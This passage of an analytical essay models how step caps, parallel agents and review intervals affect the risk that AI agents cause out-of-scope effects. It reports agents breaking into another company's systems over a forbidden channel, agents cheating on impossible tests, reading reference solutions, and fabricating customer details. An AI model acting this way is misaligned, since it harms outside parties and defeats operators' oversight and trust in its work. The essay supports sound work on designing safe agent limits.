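The chance of an out-of-scope effect equals the hazard per step times the average length of a run. On the solvable task, the agent takes about 50 steps on average, however high the cap. On the impossible task, an agent that never gives up takes an average of 952 steps under a cap of 1,000. Its hazard per step is the same, so it is 19 times as likely to cause an out-of-scope effect. A higher cap therefore adds risk only to the extent that it makes runs longer.

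With no cap, the risk approaches $e/h$. On an impossible task this is $e/(e+g)$, so an agent that never stops safely will eventually cause an out-of-scope effect. A 1% chance of stopping at each step keeps the risk below 1% under any cap. But if the agent cannot tell which tasks are impossible, it may be just as likely to stop on the solvable task, which it would then complete only 66% of the time instead of 99.5%.

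Agents with the same long-run risk can also have very different risks over a short run. Bouke compares two agents that are each as likely to succeed as to cause an out-of-scope effect. Both chances are 1% per step for the first agent and 10% for the second. Both agents have a long-run risk of 50%, but after ten steps the risk has reached 9.2% for the first and 44.6% for the second.

The assumption of constant hazards may not hold. An agent might consider forbidden methods only after the permitted ones fail. In that case $e$ would rise during the run, and the table would understate the risk of a long run.

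### The agent's attempts and the environment's barriers

An out-of-scope effect occurs only if the agent attempts it and the environment allows it. Bouke therefore writes the hazard as $e = ab$, where $a$ is the chance that the agent makes a forbidden attempt at a given step and $b$ is the chance that the attempt works. A hazard of 0.0001 could come from an agent that tries once in 1,000 steps in an environment that blocks nine attempts out of ten, or from one that tries once in 10,000 steps in an environment that blocks none.

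The two cases carry the same risk but leave different evidence. A blocked attempt does not end the run, so in the first case the operator would see an average of nine blocked attempts before one succeeded, while in the second there would be no warning.

Bouke cites two studies that measured how often agents attempted forbidden actions and how often they succeeded. Yu, Carroll and Bentley found that agents using one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In a study by Ivanov, agents attempted a forbidden action in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in 3 (12%). Agents in the two studies tried to break the rules about equally often, and their success rates differed mostly because of the environment.

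The split does not cleanly separate the agent's fault from the operator's. An agent may try more often if it notices a weak barrier, or give up after hitting a strong one. Safe stopping also depends on both the agent and the operator. In one of the 22 incidents Bouke reviewed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail, and it tried seven more times. Here $g$ was zero because of a fault in the harness, even though the agent was trying to stop.

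### Impossible tasks in a real incident

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident during a cybersecurity test. Agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages on a channel they had no permission to use, and some of them broke into another company's systems. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up on a task, which in Bouke's model means $g$ was close to zero.

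No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), despite many attempts, and many of them may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the forbidden channel.

Bouke uses these figures to compare the two groups. If agents discussed $D$ different tasks, then $0.93D$ of them were among the 198 never-solved tasks and $0.07D$ among the other 700. The share of never-solved tasks that agents discussed, divided by the same share for solved tasks, is

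$$\frac{0.93D/198}{0.07D/700} \approx 47.$$

The unknown $D$ cancels out, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the channel. Because OpenAI rounded the 93%, the ratio could be between about 44 and 51. It is valid only if both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

The ratio of 47 is per task rather than per step, and agents with unsolved tasks probably worked for longer. Longer runs alone could produce a ratio this large. In the table above, $e$ is the same for every task, yet with a cap of about 2,700 steps the impossible task without safe stopping would have 47 times the risk of the solvable one. The ratio therefore doesn't show that agents with unsolved tasks were 47 times as likely to break the rules at each step.

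OpenAI also varied its agents' reasoning level, and agents at higher levels were more likely to use the channel. Bouke reads the published chart as showing almost no participation at the three lowest of the seven levels and about 7% at the highest. OpenAI's explanation is that agents that worked longer had more chances to explore their surroundings.

Unlike a step cap, reasoning effort affects how much a model thinks as well as how long it works, so the agents may also have behaved differently at each step. Timing could also explain part of the pattern, because the first messages appeared almost a day after the first runs began, and agents with small budgets may have finished by then.

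METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a partial check on this account. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning. They found that agents usually started looking for ways to cheat when their tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents used the channel and roughly 700 joined the break-in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even here at least 94% did not take part.

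Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the break-in was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it.

METR could not confirm the ratio of 47. Checking OpenAI's figures was outside the scope of the investigation, and the records covered only agents that had used the channel, so there was no comparison group. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents made mistakes. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the required way, well above OpenAI's 22%. Some of the 700 "solved" tasks may therefore have been impossible to solve that way, and the ratio does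 not strictly compare impossible tasks with possible ones.

### Giving the agent a way out

If agents cheat partly because they cannot stop, letting them hand over an impossible task should reduce cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this on 349 software repairs in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests to contradict the written instructions and told agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated.

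The agents' prompt included an instruction to stop and report a faulty test, but the harness kept the run going after a failed submission. When the researchers added a command that handed the task to a person and ended the run immediately, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. The command lowered success on ordinary tasks only slightly.

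In Bouke's model, a handover is a safe stop, so this looks like an increase in $g$. But the option may also have made agents less inclined to cheat, which would lower $a$. We cannot separate the two effects using the overall rates alone.

Zhong and colleagues also tested ways to reduce $a$ and $b$. On a set of shorter programming problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the software repairs, hiding the tests from the agents reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

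On the benchmark, allowing up to ten submissions instead of one raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Both rates rose, as the model implies, but cheating increased far less than it would under a constant hazard. A 33% chance of cheating at every submission would have reached 98% after ten. Most of the cheating must depend on the AI model and the task, and only a small part on additional tries, so a low cap on submissions would have prevented little of it for these agents.

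### When more reasoning makes no difference

In *Test-time reasoning effort and unauthorized tool use in language-model agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found no effect of reasoning effort on forbidden actions. They gave two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, routine office work such as coding invoices and sorting bug reports. Each agent had to reach a completion rate of 100%, but could reach only 80 to 90% honestly. In two of the three versions of each scenario, the agent could close the gap by using a tool it was explicitly forbidden to use.

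The agents never tried to use the tool in 840 runs, half at the study's lowest effort setting and half at its highest. The runs were split into twelve groups by model, effort and scenario version. Even with no violations, the true violation rate could be as high as 3.50% in a group of 84 Terra runs and 5.21% in a group of 56 Sol runs, at the 95% confidence level.

Higher effort did lead the agents to investigate more, but it did not lead to misuse. The share of Terra agents that checked how the completion rate was calculated rose from 47.6% to 72.6% in the scenarios where the tool worked but this was not announced, and from 39.3% to 78.6% where the tool did nothing. However, Xu and Wu ran all the low-effort tests in a scenario before the high-effort ones, so any change in the model over time could have affected the comparison.

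Xu and Wu found no attempts to use the forbidden tool, whether successful or rejected, even though nothing blocked it, so $a$ was near zero. Bouke mistakenly reconciles this result with OpenAI's by suggesting that the harness blocked the tool, which would have made $b$ zero and violations impossible.

A better explanation is that these agents had an acceptable way to finish. They could set aside items they couldn't complete, and an agent that did this had done its job correctly even though it missed the target. The agents in OpenAI's incident often had tasks with no honest solution. An explicit ban cannot be the whole explanation, because METR found that the instructions for the agents in OpenAI's incident also specified the only permitted method. The choice of model cannot be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both cases. However, it accounted for only about 5%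 of the agents involved in the break-in, and an internal research model accounted for nearly all the rest.

The runs also differed in length. Xu and Wu allowed 20 rounds of tool use in most scenarios, and the median Terra run used 408 reasoning tokens even at the highest effort. The records that METR examined often contained millions of tokens, though these included more than reasoning. If the office agents had the hazard from the table, 0.0001 per step, and all 840 runs lasted 20 steps, there would still be a 19% chance of seeing no violations. A study of short runs can therefore find no violations even if the same hazard would produce a 9.5% risk of at least one in a 1,000-step run.

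Effort can matter more when an agent has a useful shortcut. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol read the reference solution on 15.9% of programming tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. Reading it may not have broken an explicit rule, so this result does not contradict the office study. It suggests that an agent that thinks longer finds more ways to reach its goal, and the operator then depends on the agent to choose not to use some of them.

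### What most evaluations leave out

To work out how risk grows with the cap, an operator needs to know how many runs were still going when the harness stopped them. This is why it matters that, as Bouke found, 79 of 102 evaluations count such runs as failures.

Suppose that in an evaluation with a cap of 50 steps, 30% of runs succeed, 1% cause out-of-scope effects and 69% fail. The published results would be the same whether the failed runs stopped safely or were still going at the cap. If they all stopped safely, a higher cap would leave the risk at 1%. If they all reached the cap, those agents could still cause harm given more steps. When a share $u$ of runs is unfinished at the cap and the hazards are constant, doubling the cap multiplies the risk by $1 + u$, and removing it multiplies the risk by $1/(1-u)$. With $u = 0.69$, the risk rises from 1% to 1.7% with a doubled cap and to 3.2%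 with no cap.

As with mission times, an unfinished run should count as evidence only up to its last step. Statisticians call such a run "censored". Bogdanov and colleagues treated runs that reached the step limit as censored when they tested whether agents would wait for a larger reward.

To estimate the full model, an evaluation also has to record safe stops, blocked attempts and the step at which each event happened. Bouke found that only 20 of the 102 evaluations treated both safe stopping and violations as separate outcomes, and only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones. None published everything needed to estimate the model, though Xu and Wu came closest, omitting only safe stopping. Ninety evaluations did not state whether the agent knew its budget, so their results may not apply to a different cap.

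These counts are approximate. Bouke chose the criteria to fit his own model and recorded a distinction as missing when an evaluation did not mention it. When judging whether evaluations separated exhausted budgets from failures, a second reader agreed with the first on only about three quarters of them. Counting the partial and unclear cases as merging exhausted budgets with failures would raise the figure from 79 to 90.

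### Many agents at once

Operators often run many agents in parallel, which makes a rare event in one run much more likely overall. If each of $N$ agents has a chance $F$ of causing an out-of-scope effect, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-F)^N.$$

With the same hazards as before and a cap of 1,000 steps per agent, the results are:

| Task and agent | 1 agent | 10 agents | 100 agents |
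|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task, no safe stopping | 0.50% | 4.9% | 39% |
| Impossible task, no safe stopping | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Impossible task, safe stopping | 0.99% | 9.5% | 63% |

On an impossible task without safe stopping, ten agents with 1,000 steps each carry the same total risk as one agent with 10,000. On a solvable task, the ten agents carry about ten times the risk of the single agent. The single agent stops when it succeeds, but when one of the ten succeeds, the other nine continue until they finish too. Parallel runs can therefore be riskier than one long run, unless the harness stops every agent as soon as one succeeds.

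The formula fails when the runs are not independent, which can happen when agents share the same model, weak barrier or impossible task. Suppose an operator assigns 100 agents to one task that has a 50% chance of being impossible, and the agents never stop safely. A single agent's risk is then 5%, and the formula gives a 99.4% chance of at least one out-of-scope effect. The true chance is 70%, the average of 39% if the task is solvable and almost 100% if it is not.

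If we assume nothing about how the agents' risks depend on each other, the chance that at least one agent causes an effect can be anywhere from $F$ to $NF$, capped at 100%. It is $F$ if the agents all cause an effect together or not at all, and $NF$ if no two ever cause one together. For 100 agents with a risk of 0.5% each, the range is 0.5% to 50%.

Agents that communicate can also change each other's hazards. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the forbidden channel for at least four hours before the break-in began soon joined the break-in. They had shared information and assigned each other work, and some cited what the others were doing as a reason to continue. A value of $F$ estimated from agents working alone would not apply to such a group. Communication could also reduce the risk if agents shared legitimate solutions or warned each other to stop, and in one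 case an agent persuaded another not to contact an outsider.

Dependence between agents affects the size of an incident as well as its likelihood. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.5% chance of breaking a rule, five will break it on average, whether or not they influence each other. Independent agents would usually produce a few separate violations, while agents that copy one another might produce none in most sets of runs and hundreds in a few.

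## How to set a step limit

An operator who decides how much risk of an out-of-scope effect to accept in each run can calculate the largest step cap that stays within it. In the competing-hazards model with constant hazards, the risk by step $K$ is $\frac{e}{h}[1-(1-h)^K]$, where $e$ is the hazard of an out-of-scope effect and $h$ is the chance that the run ends at a given step for any reason. If the operator tolerates a risk of $r$, solving for $K$ gives the limit that Bouke derives:

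$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1 - r h/e)}{\ln(1-h)} \right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down. If $r$ is at least $e/h$, the risk never exceeds $r$ however long the run lasts, and no finite limit is needed. With the same invented hazards as before, including $e = 0.0001$, the largest caps are:

| Task and agent | Tolerated risk 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task, no safe stopping | 34 | no limit | no limit |
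| Impossible task, no safe stopping | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Impossible task, safe stopping | 28 | 69 | no limit |

The "no limit" entries depend on the agent finishing or giving up as often as the model assumes. An operator rarely knows in advance which tasks are impossible, so the middle row is the prudent choice. Its cap is approximately $r/e$, which here is $0.01/0.0001 = 100$ steps. This cap is safe as long as the hazard never rises above $e$, because the risk over $K$ steps is at most $K$ times the highest hazard at any step. Halving $e$ doubles the cap, so if the work needs more than 100 steps, the operator can reduce the hazard, for example by removing permissions the agent doesn't need.

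### How much evidence a low hazard takes

The formula is easy to use once the operator knows $e$, but rare events are hard to measure. Suppose an agent takes $n$ steps without an out-of-scope effect. The highest hazard that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies $(1-e)^n = 0.05$, so the 95% upper bound is

$$e \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An operator with 10,000 clean steps can therefore rule out hazards above about 0.0003. With a tolerated risk of 1%, this justifies a cap of only 33 steps. A cap of $K$ requires $3/n \le 0.01/K$, or about $300K$ clean steps, which is 30,000 for a cap of 100 and 300,000 for a cap of 1,000. A single out-of-scope effect during the test raises the requirement to about $470K$ steps.

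If the hazard is constant, it doesn't matter how the steps used to estimate it are divided among runs. If it varies, short runs are no evidence about later steps, and routine tasks are poor evidence about impossible ones.

Counting blocked attempts can reduce the amount of testing needed. Since $e = ab$, an operator can estimate $a$ by running the agent in a closed test environment and counting how often it attempts something forbidden, then estimate $b$ by separately measuring how often the real barriers would fail. If the agent makes one forbidden attempt per 1,000 steps, 30,000 steps will contain about 30 attempts, enough to estimate $a$ to within about 18% (one standard error). The product is only an estimate because the agent may behave differently when it meets different barriers.

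A hazard estimate made under one step limit may also be wrong under another if the agent knows its budget. An operator who wants to raise the limit therefore has to test again at the higher limit, preferably before giving the agent access to anything important.

### How many steps useful work takes

The risk formula gives only a maximum for the step limit. To see how many steps are useful, the operator can look at the step counts of successful runs on similar tasks, then set the limit at a high percentile of those counts. A limit at the 95th percentile, for example, would cut off one in 20 of the runs that would have succeeded.

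One run per task isn't enough to set a step limit. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, from a project that measures the reliability of agents, reports that the tokens and computation an agent uses vary widely from run to run, and that agents often fail at tasks they have solved before. A task that took 40 steps yesterday might take 90 today. An average or a handful of runs would hide this variation. With 59 successful runs, there is a 95% chance that the longest one exceeds the true 95th percentile, but the hazard requires far more testing.

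The old cap can distort these figures, because logs from runs with a cap of 50 can't contain a success at step 70. It is better to collect the step counts in a test environment with a generous cap.

A percentile also doesn't show whether the last few successes justify the risk of getting them. For that, the operator has to ask what each further block of steps adds. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, report how many tasks agents had completed by different turns on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. On the airline tasks, the small open model GLM-4-9B had completed 14.7% by turn 10, 26.7% by turn 20 and 28.7% by turn 30. The table combines these results with an invented hazard of 0.0001 per turn:

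| Turns | Added success | Added risk, at most | Harm that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 14.7 points | 0.1 points | 147 times the value of a completed task |
| 11–20 | 12.0 points | 0.1 points | 120 times |
| 21–30 | 2.0 points | 0.1 points | 20 times |

If an out-of-scope effect is 50 times as bad as a completed task is good, the cap should be 20 turns rather than 30. The added 2.0 points come from only three of 150 runs, so an operator would want more data before relying on the last row.

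A bigger problem is that only one of the 43 runs that completed their task did so without breaking a safety rule. A percentile based on all 43 would mostly show how long agents take to finish when they break the rules. Operators should calculate it using only runs that succeeded without breaking a safety rule.

### When more turns do not produce safe work

Sah and colleagues studied what happens when a harness checks every action before carrying it out. They ran GLM-4-9B, capped at 30 turns, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, capped at 15, on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, three times each. In the basic design, the harness carried out each action immediately. In two other designs, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier that could reject an action and explain why. One of these included the company's safety rules in the verifier's instructions, such as confirming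 a customer's identity before changing a booking.

| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

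The verifier barely changed the overall success rate and rarely led to safe success. It also doubled or nearly tripled the number of tokens used. In one run, it worked as intended. The agent tried to change a booking without checking who the customer was, and the verifier blocked the change. The agent then asked for identification and finished the task properly.

More often, agents used customer or order details they had made up. An audit found this in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the verifier stopped 94.1% of the model's non-compliant proposals on the same tasks. If both figures counted the same violations, and the audit counted only actions that the harness carried out, the verifier would have had to reject around 10,000 proposals, but all the agents together had about 2,400 series of rejections. Either the verifier missed most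 of what the audit found, or the audit also counted proposals that the verifier had blocked, in which case some of the successes counted as unsafe were safe.

Sah and colleagues tested whether the agents needed more turns by running GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks with caps of 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 turns. Success rose from 3.2% at 15 turns to 5.2% at 30 and then stopped rising. Safe success stayed near zero at every cap. They conclude that the model's reasoning, not its turn budget, limited its performance.

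This may be right, but the test is weaker than it looks. The model completed only 3.2% of the shop tasks here, compared with about 21% in the main experiment, which had the same cap of 15 turns. The paper mentions random variation in the simulated customers, but repeated runs in the main experiment differed by only a few points, so something else had probably changed. It also cites the model's flat success rate after turn 15 in the main experiment, but no run there could go past turn 15. The better evidence is that, without a verifier, the success rate was already rising more slowly before then. It went from 20.3% at turn 10 to 21.2% at turn 15, although at least half of the runs used all 15 turns.

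The harness also limited retries. The verifier could reject up to three proposals in one turn, and after the third rejection the harness carried out the last proposal anyway so that the run could continue. This happened in 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, and only one of the 28 completed its task. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if the third rejection had ended the run, the agents lost that one success. The reason for rejection was the same all three times, so they argue that more retries would not have helped.

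They adopted this rule to keep their experiment moving and counted any resulting violations. An operator who copied it would allow a forbidden action because the agent had requested it three times. When retries run out, the harness should keep the action blocked and end the run, or hand the decision to a person.

### What should happen at the limit

When the agent reaches the step cap, the harness should stop taking actions, save the state and report the task as unfinished. Toolkits differ in how much of this they do. Anthropic's Agent SDK returns an error that identifies the limit, along with a session number that lets the developer resume the run. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that a run in the company's Python toolkit ends with an error unless the developer supplies a replacement message, such as one saying that the agent couldn't finish within the turn limit.

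If an agent only returns an error when it reaches its step limit, work can be lost. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reports being unable to recover the last tool result after an agent hit its turn limit, though the agent seemed to have completed some of the work. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi describes a similar problem with LangGraph, a toolkit from the company LangChain. Losing the record of which customers an agent has already refunded is worse than losing a draft answer, because the next run may refund them again.

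Saving the state does not fully solve this. LangChain warns that a resumed run restarts the interrupted part of the program from its beginning and repeats any outside effects that part already had. An agent that sent an email just before it stopped could send it again. The harness therefore needs to record each outside action and check that record before repeating one.

An unfinished result also needs a clear label. LangChain's *Max Iterations* describes an older version of the company's software that returned a fixed message saying the agent had stopped at its limit. Developers could instead have the model write one final answer. That could be useful for a question the agent had half researched, but it is risky if the next person or program treats the answer as completed work.

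The agent needs some steps in reserve for all this. Even for a simple task, Anthropic advises developers to allow one turn more than the work requires, so that the agent can write its final response. An agent in the middle of a database migration may need many more, because leaving the migration half done could be worse than finishing or undoing it. With a cap of 100, the harness could let the agent work normally until step 85 and then allow it only to save, undo or report. Those last 15 steps also carry risk, so they have to count towards the cap.

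### What toolkit defaults protect

Default limits vary widely across major toolkits. OpenAI's *Running agents* gives a default of 10 turns for its JavaScript toolkit. LangGraph's default is 25 "super-steps", according to LangChain, and Google's *Runtime Configuration* lists 500 model calls. Anthropic's toolkit lets the agent continue until it finishes unless the developer sets a limit, as does Docker's, according to *Budget*.

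These limits are usually meant to prevent loops and to control cost and running time. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* says its limit prevents infinite loops. UiPath's *Agents release notes* (2025) mention loops, cost and running time, and say developers can set the limit between 1 and 100 rounds. The toolkit makers Agno and CrewAI give similar reasons. OpenAI calls its default of 10 turns a "safety limit" but doesn't explain what it protects against.

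A limit that protects against loops is easy to raise when a task needs more steps. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* suggests doing so for complex programs and gives an example with a limit of 1,000. Raising the limit makes sense if loops are the only danger, but for an agent with a hazard of 0.0001 per step on an impossible task, going from 25 steps to 1,000 raises the risk of an out-of-scope effect from 0.25% to 9.5%. The default was not meant to control this risk, so a developer who keeps it has not made a decision about safety.

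The units are also hard to compare. In OpenAI's *Runner*, a turn is one call to the model plus any tool calls that follow, so an agent that uses five tools per turn can take 50 actions within a limit of 10 turns. In LangGraph, several parts of a program can run in parallel during one super-step. Pydantic's toolkit leaves some automatic retries out of its count of requests. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, rejected proposals did not use up turns. An operator who wants to control how many chances an agent has to do harm should count individual actions, which none of these units measures exactly.

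### Limits on time, money and particular actions

Step caps work best alongside other limits, because each kind misses something:

| Limit on | Useful against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Too many chances to do harm | One step that starts a script and changes thousands of files |
| Time | Stuck commands and long unattended runs | A fast agent that takes many actions per minute |
| Money | High total use, including by helper agents | A cheap model that gets more steps for the same price |
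| Retries after a refusal | Repeated attempts at a forbidden action | Forbidden actions that no check refuses |
| Consecutive steps without progress | Long runs on impossible tasks | Progress by forbidden means |
| Irreversible actions | Lasting damage | Actions the operator wrongly thought reversible |

A spending cap is a particularly poor substitute for a step limit. If the price of a model halves, the same cap allows twice as many steps and up to twice the risk. Spending caps are also slightly inexact. Anthropic's toolkit counts the cost of a response only after it arrives, so a run can exceed its cap by the cost of that response, plus whatever its helper agents spend before they stop.

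A limit on retries should cover the whole run as well as each turn. In Sah and colleagues' study, more than 95% of rejection streaks were only one rejection long, so a limit of three in a row would almost never apply, even to an agent that made a forbidden proposal every other turn. The limit on steps without progress is the enforced stopping rule that helped agents with a failing search tool. It targets impossible tasks, where a step cap matters most.

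Limiting irreversible actions is the most direct protection. Suppose only emails and payments can do lasting harm, and each has a 0.2% chance of being harmful. A limit of five such actions keeps the risk to at most 1%, whether the agent takes 50 other steps or 5,000. The agent can then read, test and revise at length, as long as those steps are harmless. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a similar arrangement. Agents have read-only access, and a separate system validates and records each write they request, such as a comment, and limits how often they can write.

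### Renewable limits

A low step cap can stop an agent before it finishes its task. Claude Opus 4.6 completed far more web tasks with 200 steps than with 100, and a strict safety limit would have prevented many of those completions. A low cap might even make an agent less safe, if the agent skips its checks or takes a forbidden shortcut because it is running out of steps. There is little evidence for this. Nabi and colleagues found that telling an agent about a tight budget made little difference to its success, but they did not look for forbidden shortcuts.

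A renewable limit avoids most of the waste. The agent stops after 100 steps and gets another 100 only if a review finds that it is making acceptable progress. With the hazards used earlier, only 13% of runs on a solvable task last long enough to need the review.

Reviewing a run before renewing its step limit reduces risk only if the review ends some runs. On an impossible task with no safe way to stop, a 100-step limit renewed automatically nine times carries the same 9.5% risk as a single limit of 1,000 steps. This could easily happen with Pydantic's toolkit, because its ordinary limits apply to one run at a time. Pydantic's *Spend* describes a separate tool for budgets that cover longer periods. If a program restarts an agent whenever it reaches its limit, the operator also needs a limit for the whole job.

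Now suppose each review ends 80% of the runs on impossible tasks. If the risk in one block of steps is $p$, and a share $c$ of the surviving runs continues after each review, the total risk with unlimited renewals is

$$\frac{p}{1-c(1-p)}.$$

With blocks of 100 steps, $p$ is about 1.0% and $c$ is 0.2, so the total is 1.2%. Blocks of 80 steps would keep the total just below 1%. If the reviews wrongly ended 10% of the unfinished runs on solvable tasks, the agent would lose only about 1.5% of those tasks with blocks of 100. These figures assume that each review is equally good at spotting an impossible task, but a reviewer who misses the problem once may well miss it again.

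A renewable limit may also give the agent less reason to hurry, if the agent knows that the harness will save unfinished work and that someone may let it continue. Researchers could test this by giving agents 100 steps, describing the limit as final in some runs and renewable in others, and comparing how often they skip checks or attempt forbidden actions before step 100.

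## How often to check in on a running agent

A check-in is a planned point at which a person or a monitor reviews a run before it continues. More frequent check-ins take more of the reviewer's time but leave an unnoticed error less time to do damage. Computer engineers faced almost the same trade-off in the 1970s when deciding how often a long-running program should save its work.

### The checkpoint problem

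A program that runs for many hours may crash before it finishes. If it has saved its state, it can restart from the last saved point, called a checkpoint, and repeat only the work done since then. But saving takes time. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out the interval between checkpoints that loses the least time overall.

The same reasoning applies to reviews of an agent. Let $C$ be the cost of one review, measured in steps, $\lambda$ the chance of an error at each step, and $\tau$ the number of steps between reviews. Reviews then cost $C/\tau$ per step. An error happens on average halfway between two reviews, so each one wastes about $\tau/2$ steps, which comes to $\lambda\tau/2$ per step. The total to minimise is

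$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative, $-C/\tau^2 + \lambda/2$, to zero gives

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda}}.$$

If a review takes as long as two steps and errors occur at a rate of 0.01 per step, the best interval is $\sqrt{400} = 20$ steps. Young's own example was an IBM computer that failed every 14.7 hours on average and took 15 seconds to save its work. The formula gave an interval of 21 minutes. Engineers still use the formula fifty years later, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

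An operator can use the formula with rough estimates. If errors are four times as common as the operator thinks, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, but the total cost is only 25% above the minimum.

The simple formula assumes that a review takes little time compared with the work done between errors. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) derives a more exact version, which gives 18.7 steps instead of 20 in the example above. Daly also found that the time needed to restart after a failure doesn't affect the best interval, because every failure adds that time however often the program saves. For an agent, this means that slow repairs justify more frequent reviews only if repairs take longer when errors go unnoticed for longer.

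### Errors that go unnoticed

Young assumed that someone notices a failure as soon as it happens. A crashed program stops, but an agent that has misunderstood its task keeps working. Programs can fail in a similar way through "silent errors", which corrupt a result without stopping the program. *Quand Amdahl rencontre Young/Daly* (2017) analyses these errors together with crashes.

With silent errors, $\tau/2$ is the average number of steps the agent takes between making a mistake and the next review. The formula stays the same if the reviewer can find the first mistake and keep everything before it. If the reviewer can only restore the last approved version, all the work since then is lost, wherever the mistake was. The second term then doubles to $\lambda\tau$, and the best interval falls to $\sqrt{C/\lambda}$, or 14 steps.

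An unnoticed error may also do more harm than wasting the agent's time. Suppose each step in undetected error does damage $D$, again measured in steps. The second term becomes $\lambda D\tau/2$, and the best interval is

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda D}}.$$

With $D = 25$, perhaps because the agent is changing a program that customers are using, it should stop for review every 4 steps.

Reviewers also miss things. If each review catches an error with probability $q$, independently of earlier reviews, it takes $1/q$ reviews on average to find it. The first comes after about half an interval and each later one after a full interval, so the error lasts $\tau(1/q - 1/2)$ steps on average. The best interval is then

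$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{C}{\lambda D\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right)}}.$$

If a review catches an error only half the time and $D = 1$, this gives about 11.5 steps. The table shows the combined cost of reviews and errors per step of work, with $C = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.01$:

| Steps between reviews | $D = 1$ | $D = 1$, reviews catch half | $D = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
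| 10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.60 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 5.05 |

The error rate here should include only mistakes the agent would not soon fix itself. The independence assumption matters more, because it fails when a reviewer keeps missing the same mistake.

### Actions that need review beforehand

All these formulas assume that the reviewer can undo an error, but some errors, such as a payment to the wrong account, do their full damage at once. If harmful irreversible actions arise at a rate $\lambda_I$ per step and each does damage $L$, the average damage is $\lambda_I L$ per step. This does not depend on the review interval $\tau$, so shortening the interval cannot reduce it. The reviewer has to check such actions before the agent takes them.

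Suppose an irreversible action has probability $p$ of being harmful, and a reviewer would catch a harmful action with probability $q$. Let $L$ be the loss from a harmful action and $C$ the effort of a review, both measured in steps of work. Reviewing the action first is worthwhile if $pqL > C$. With $p = 0.002$, $q = 0.5$ and $C = 2$, the loss has to exceed 2,000 steps. Deleting a customer database easily meets that test, but sending a slightly wrong email to a colleague may not.

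Few actions seem to need this treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls by the company's customers' agents and classed only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, a run of 100 tool calls would contain fewer than one irreversible call on average, so reviewing only those would take fewer than 2 steps, compared with 200 for reviewing every call. However, the company's model Claude classified the calls, often without seeing their context. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to reverse, so an agent that issues refunds might need far more reviews.

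### How people supervise agents

Anthropic also measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this period a turn, and it can contain many steps. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell slightly.

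New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary as they gain experience.

That may be true, but a higher interruption rate per turn does not show that people watch more closely. A user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, and a long turn offers more chances to interrupt than a short one. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Interruptions per hour of work and the share of serious mistakes that users caught would be better evidence.

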